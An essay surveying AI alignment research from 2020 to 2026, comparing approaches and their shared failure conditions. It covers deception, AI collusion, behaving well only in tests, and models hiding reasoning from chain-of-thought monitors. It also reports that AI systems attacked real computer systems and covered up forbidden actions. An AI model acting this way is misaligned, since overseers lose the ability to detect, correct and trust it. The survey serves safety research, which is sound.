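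Worley also counted IDA's opportunities to stop and check as an advantage over NEA, but not over AVL. Suppose that, in the first illustration, checks between rounds catch half of IDA's failures before they do harm. IDA's false positive risk then falls from 0.28 to 0.14, below AVL's 0.2 if AVL has no comparable checks. Developers might be able to build checks into AVL too, but Worley doesn't discuss this.

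Ten months before he ranked AVL safest, Worley had argued in his own paper that inferring values from behaviour would reliably fail because of Goodhart's curse. The post doesn't list this among AVL's risks, although fitting the data too closely is a related problem. The curse could also affect IDA, because people who keep choosing whichever AI looks most aligned are optimizing for appearances. AVL might therefore still be the safer of the two, but Worley had given reasons to expect both to fail.

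Worley compared NEA, which he admitted was a straw category, to an approach that an earlier generation might have tried with hand-programmed AI. He wrote that the research behind NEA was more likely to improve IDA or AVL than to replace them. He believed AVL was safer than IDA, but he mainly wanted to demonstrate the method and hoped others would apply it to more specific proposals. He invited readers to argue about AVL and IDA in the comments, but nobody commented.

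### Whether approaches fail together

Worley compared the approaches as if developers would rely on only one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) instead starts from defence in depth, in which several protections each have a chance to prevent a disaster. If ten techniques each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, which is worse than relying on a single technique with a 1 in 100 chance of failing.

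Dung and Mai therefore ask which techniques are vulnerable to the same conditions. They consider seven:

- **Safety tax:** the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AIs that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
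- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
- **Dangerous generalization:** a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

The table gives their assessment of each technique, following their written discussion.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
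|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Rewards outputs that people prefer | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalization |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI judges outputs by written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as RLAIF |
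| Debate | AIs argue before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalization; safety tax unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and alters internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, dangerous generalization |
| Scientist AI | Explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Safety tax, capability jumps; collusion unclear |
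| IDA | Trains a model to match a human with AI help | Safety tax, early deception, collusion, dangerous generalization |

Their main finding is that the techniques that need few extra resources have nearly the same weaknesses. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all fit the usual way of training language models, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because debate may expose the early deception that could make representation engineering fail. Dangerous generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

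Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the table doesn't measure how often techniques would fail together. Some entries depend on how developers would use a technique. For example, Dung and Mai exempt IDA from emergent misalignment because they assume it doesn't begin with a pretrained model. They also think IDA can withstand capability jumps, because a human decides how to divide each task and so controls which skills the AI learns. Worley, by contrast, thought IDA was more dangerous because the AI's capability grows from round to round.

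A ranking of single approaches can't show which ones to combine. If Worley was right that IDA fails whenever AVL does, IDA would be useless as a backup for AVL. In the first illustration, both would fail with probability 0.2, the same as the risk of AVL alone. If IDA instead failed independently with probability 0.19, the chance of both failing would be 0.2 × 0.19, or about 0.04. Even an approach that ranked last could be the most useful addition if it failed in different circumstances from the others. Developers would still have to make the combined approaches work together, which may be hard with IDA. Dung and Mai point out that IDA assumes a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's leading models gain most of their abilities in pretraining, before alignment training begins.

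## How overviews from 2021 to 2026 divide the field

Neel Nanda spent a year trying to get into alignment research and found the field confusing. In 2021, having just joined the AI company Anthropic, he published an overview that sorts the work by the motives behind it. He thought well of Shah's overviews, but he wanted to explain why people with the same worry do such different things. He described five kinds of work:

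- **Addressing threat models:** start from a particular account of how AGI could cause a disaster, and work against it.
- **Building safe AGI:** draw up a plan for a safe system and look for its weak points.
- **Robustly good approaches:** do work that would help in many possible futures, such as interpretability.
- **Deconfusion:** clarify concepts such as agency and values before relying on them.
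- **Field-building:** bring in more researchers.

In this scheme, IDA is a plan for safe AGI and embedded agency is deconfusion, so the two don't look like rivals, although they did on Worley's list. Ben Pace made much the same distinction in 2020 when he described MIRI's research as science rather than engineering.

When a reader asked how the field's resources were divided, Nanda answered that much of the safety work in industry went into aligning large language models, mostly with RLHF. He said the other large groups of researchers were at MIRI, which mostly did deconfusion, and at CHAI, where the most common topic, he guessed, was assistance games. He described most other areas as fairly small.

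A survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, divides the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training a system to be aligned, and backward alignment is checking whether it is aligned and governing its use. All four of Worley's approaches belong to forward alignment, with the checks between rounds of IDA as a partial exception. This is a strange gap in a list meant for comparing false positive risk, because backward alignment would catch a false positive.

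### Two overviews from 2025

Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, was the corresponding author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first, at the model level, uses robust training and "amplified oversight", DeepMind's term for scalable oversight, to try to produce an aligned AI. The second, at the system level, uses monitoring and access control to limit the harm if the AI is misaligned anyway. Interpretability and several other techniques support these measures. The paper also outlines how developers could combine all of these into a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use.

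Shah's 2020 talk already included most of these parts, but as problems for different researchers to work on, while here they are layers protecting a single system. The second layer also changes Worley's question. If monitoring and access control work, a developer can be wrong about a model and still avoid the catastrophe Worley feared, so the risk depends on all the layers together and not on the alignment scheme alone.

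The most detailed overview is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series. It covers roughly the twelve months to 30 November 2025. The previous edition mainly divided work into controlling AI and understanding it. The 2025 edition instead separates black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, from white-box work, which looks inside the model, and it also has several other sections. The table gives the number of research agendas in each section and the number of papers and posts listed under them. Some papers are counted more than once because they appear under several agendas.

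| Section | What the work involves | Agendas | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Training, instructing or monitoring a model from the outside | 25 | 222 |
| White-box safety | Studying or altering a model's internal workings | 14 | 202 |
| Evals | Testing what models can do and how they behave | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | Developing mathematics and concepts for agents and alignment | 9 | 65 |
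| Multi-agent first | Studying groups of AIs, people and institutions | 6 | 62 |
| Make AI solve it | Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 |
| Safety by construction | Designing systems that offer assurances about what they will do | 3 | 13 |

Like Worley, Arb Research has no single principle for deciding what counts as an approach. Papers may belong to the same agenda because they share methods or aims, or just because the same people lead and collaborate on them. The reviewers also tried having an AI build the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good.

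The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is better for telling large areas from small ones than for exact comparisons. It has about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but the reviewers say they also searched harder, and they estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year. They are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. In the comments, a reader involved in one agenda reported that its entry gave invented titles for three real outputs and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. The reviewers said they had written the review themselves and used language models only for limited tasks.

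Another of the review's classifications comes closer to Worley's purpose. The reviewers label most agendas by how hard a version of the alignment problem they are meant to handle, using a scheme by Richard Ngo, who had questioned Worley's decision-theory entry in 2020. In the worst case, AIs commonly seek power and can deceive people without any practice. Debate, agent foundations and brain-like AI safety are aimed at this case, while the training methods most AI companies use are aimed at an average one. The labels describe only what researchers hope to handle, so a method meant for the worst case may still fail in an easier one.

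### Where the four approaches of 2020 stand

**Iterated distillation and amplification** has no agenda of its own in the 2025 review. Its central idea, that AI can help people supervise AI, continues in scalable oversight, and most of that work appears under "Make AI solve it". Researchers on debate hope that, in the long run, it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. Researchers on weak-to-strong generalization look for the point at which a weaker model can no longer supervise a stronger one. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a model to optimise only its immediate step, while an overseer with a longer view approves or rejects that step. It combines two ideas that Hubinger discussed separately in 2020, myopia and training for approval.

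Scalable oversight now has dedicated teams. Arb Research lists an amplified oversight team at Google DeepMind and Jan Leike's Scalable Alignment team at Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute works on debate. Arb's staff estimates for scalable oversight total 20 to 80 full-time researchers, excluding debate, for which it gives no figure. But the repeated cycle that gave IDA its name has faded. One likely reason is that, as Dung and Mai point out, IDA doesn't match the way developers train today's leading models.

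**Ambitious value learning** has no entry either. The closest entries are assistance games, studied by Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and others, and reinforcement learning safety, which includes attempts to infer rewards with provable guarantees. The review lists only 5 papers for the first and 11 for the second. In 2021, Nanda thought assistance games were probably the main topic at one of the field's largest groups, so this line of work seems to have become a smaller share of the field, though publication counts can't show whether fewer people are doing it.

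AI companies have put more effort into writing values down. They write a detailed description of how a model should behave, often called a constitution or model spec, and train the model to follow it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is no obstacle here because this approach doesn't infer a person's values from their behaviour. But it brings back the older difficulty of putting what people want into words and getting the model to apply those words in situations the writers never considered.

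Some newer research rejects the goal of ambitious value learning. One group argues that human values can't be separated from the practices and institutions in which people exercise them, and that treating them as a utility function is a basic mistake. They want to align an AI with a role, such as adviser or collaborator. Another group would align AI with the kind of civic principles that let people with different values live together, partly to avoid having to learn a utility function. The reviewers estimate that each agenda has ten or fewer full-time researchers.

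**Embedded agency** is now part of agent foundations, in the theory section. Abram Demski still works on it, and also on "tiling agents", the question of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. That question is close to the successor problem in his and Garrabrant's survey. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter wrote a 2025 paper on how a standard mathematical model of an ideal agent fails when the agent is part of its own environment, as Emmy is.

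The reviewers describe how this theory could eventually lead to the design of AI that stays safe as it reflects on and changes itself. That goal is distant, but it is closer to Worley's original "decision theorized agent" than MIRI's plans were as Rob Bensinger described them in 2020. None of the eight theory agendas with a staff estimate has more than ten full-time researchers, and agent foundations has no estimate. In 2021, Nanda named MIRI's deconfusion work as one of the field's few large concentrations of researchers, so theory probably has a smaller share of the field now. Demski is more hopeful than one might expect from these figures. The reviewers quote him recalling years of watching research partners drift apart, and then a sense in 2025 that he and his colleagues had "arrived at a shared space".

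**Brain emulation** has the smallest successor, brain-like AGI safety, which has six listed outputs and an estimated one to five full-time staff. It is the closest match, though none of the agendas aims to emulate a whole brain. Its main researcher is Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, the institute that funds the agenda. He wants to find out how hardwired circuits in the brain produce social and moral instincts, and then perhaps adapt some of them for AI.

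This addresses the gap in Worley's entry, because Byrnes is looking for the part of the brain that supplies values. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that a brain-like AI would have an explicit reward function, so its alignment would depend heavily on that function's design. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to design one that would align the AI, and that recent progress in AI doesn't remove the problem. His agenda matters most if AGI works as he expects, by planning and learning continually from reward, and much less if it is developed from today's language models.

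The next table combines these findings. The 2020 sources contain no counts of researchers, so the last column is a judgement based on Nanda's description of 2021 and Arb Research's figures for 2025.

| Approach in 2020 | Present home | Who works on it | Size in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | Scalable oversight | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute | 25 outputs; 20–80 staff, not counting debate | The family has grown, but IDA has no entry of its own |
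| Ambitious value learning | Assistance games and reinforcement learning safety | Russell, Dragan and others | 16 outputs; 20–70 staff, not counting assistance games | Probably a smaller share of the field |
| Embedded agency | Agent foundations and tiling agents | Demski, Wyeth and others | 14 outputs; 1–10 staff on tiling agents, no estimate for the rest | Probably a smaller share of the field |
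| Brain emulation | Brain-like AGI safety | Byrnes and a few others | 6 outputs; 1–5 staff | Still very small; no entry for emulation itself |

### The large categories that Worley's list lacked

The biggest category by staff is what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a language model according to how good its outputs are. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people do this "in some sense", mostly in AI companies. Iterative alignment includes RLHF and descends from the reward modeling in Leike's post, which Rice had linked in the thread.

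This category looks risky by Worley's standard. He wanted schemes to depend on as few assumptions as possible, and the reviewers list about ten behind iterative alignment. These include that AI will improve smoothly, that training won't produce a model with its own hidden objective, and that a model can't deceive people well on its first attempt. Researchers can test several of these assumptions on existing models, which was less true of the assumptions behind the 2020 approaches. But such tests may not show whether the assumptions will hold for much more capable models.

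The linked sources also covered interpretability, which has since become one of the largest areas of alignment research. Shah discussed it in both his podcast and his talk, and Hubinger relied on it in most of his eleven proposals. Hubinger's Microscope AI was a forerunner of Scientist AI, the design in Dung and Mai's comparison that explains the world without pursuing goals. Some current work on groups of AIs recalls Drexler's prediction of many narrow AI services, which Shah described in 2019. Control, which aims to use models safely even if they are misaligned, extends the work Shah grouped under preventing catastrophe.

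By contrast, none of the 2020 overviews had a heading for evaluations, although Hubinger's inspections had a similar purpose. In 2025, Arb Research found so many evaluations that it gave them their own section. The review's largest agenda, with 57 papers and posts, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model or try to provoke bad behaviour. Other evaluations test a model for dangerous knowledge, deception, or the ability to copy itself to other computers.

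Good results on such tests can create false confidence, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Researchers now have a group of evaluations just for the ability to tell the two apart. Critics object that the scenarios in deception tests are contrived, and that the models may be playing along with a story instead of scheming. If the critics are right, some tests exaggerate the danger, which would be a false negative in Worley's terms.

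Monitoring a model's written reasoning is new too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. The 2020 overviews could not have included this, because language models did not yet routinely reason in writing. Monitoring partly addresses Shah's example of the plagiarised novel. But it helps only if the text reflects the model's real reasoning, and training a model to produce clean-looking reasoning may teach it to hide reasoning that would look bad.

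The 2020 lists also had nothing like character training, in which developers shape the personality a model presents, encouraging traits such as honesty and discouraging flattery. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment team works on the "ideal persona" for its model Claude. The approach depends on language models' ability to take on different characters, which no one in the thread considered. A related new subject is emergent misalignment, one of the conditions in Dung and Mai's comparison. It suggests that a model's traits are connected, which is worrying if developers instil a bad one by accident but could also help them instil good ones.

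### Interpretability in December 2026

The 2025 review can give a misleading picture of where interpretability is heading. Its white-box agenda with the most papers, 44, is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can hope to understand. Reverse engineering, which tries to recover the algorithms a model has learned, has the second most. But Google DeepMind had already published negative results from sparse coding and made it a lower priority. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues then announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

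Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic research on how models think and generalise.

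One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors have to examine their internal activity directly. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent.

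Lindsey also wants to be able to explain misbehaviour after it happens. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was thinking at the time, and they may not be able to learn this from its written account.

One of the newer tools comes from Anthropic, which has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. This is a less ambitious goal than fully explaining the model's mechanisms, and a fluent translation may still be wrong.
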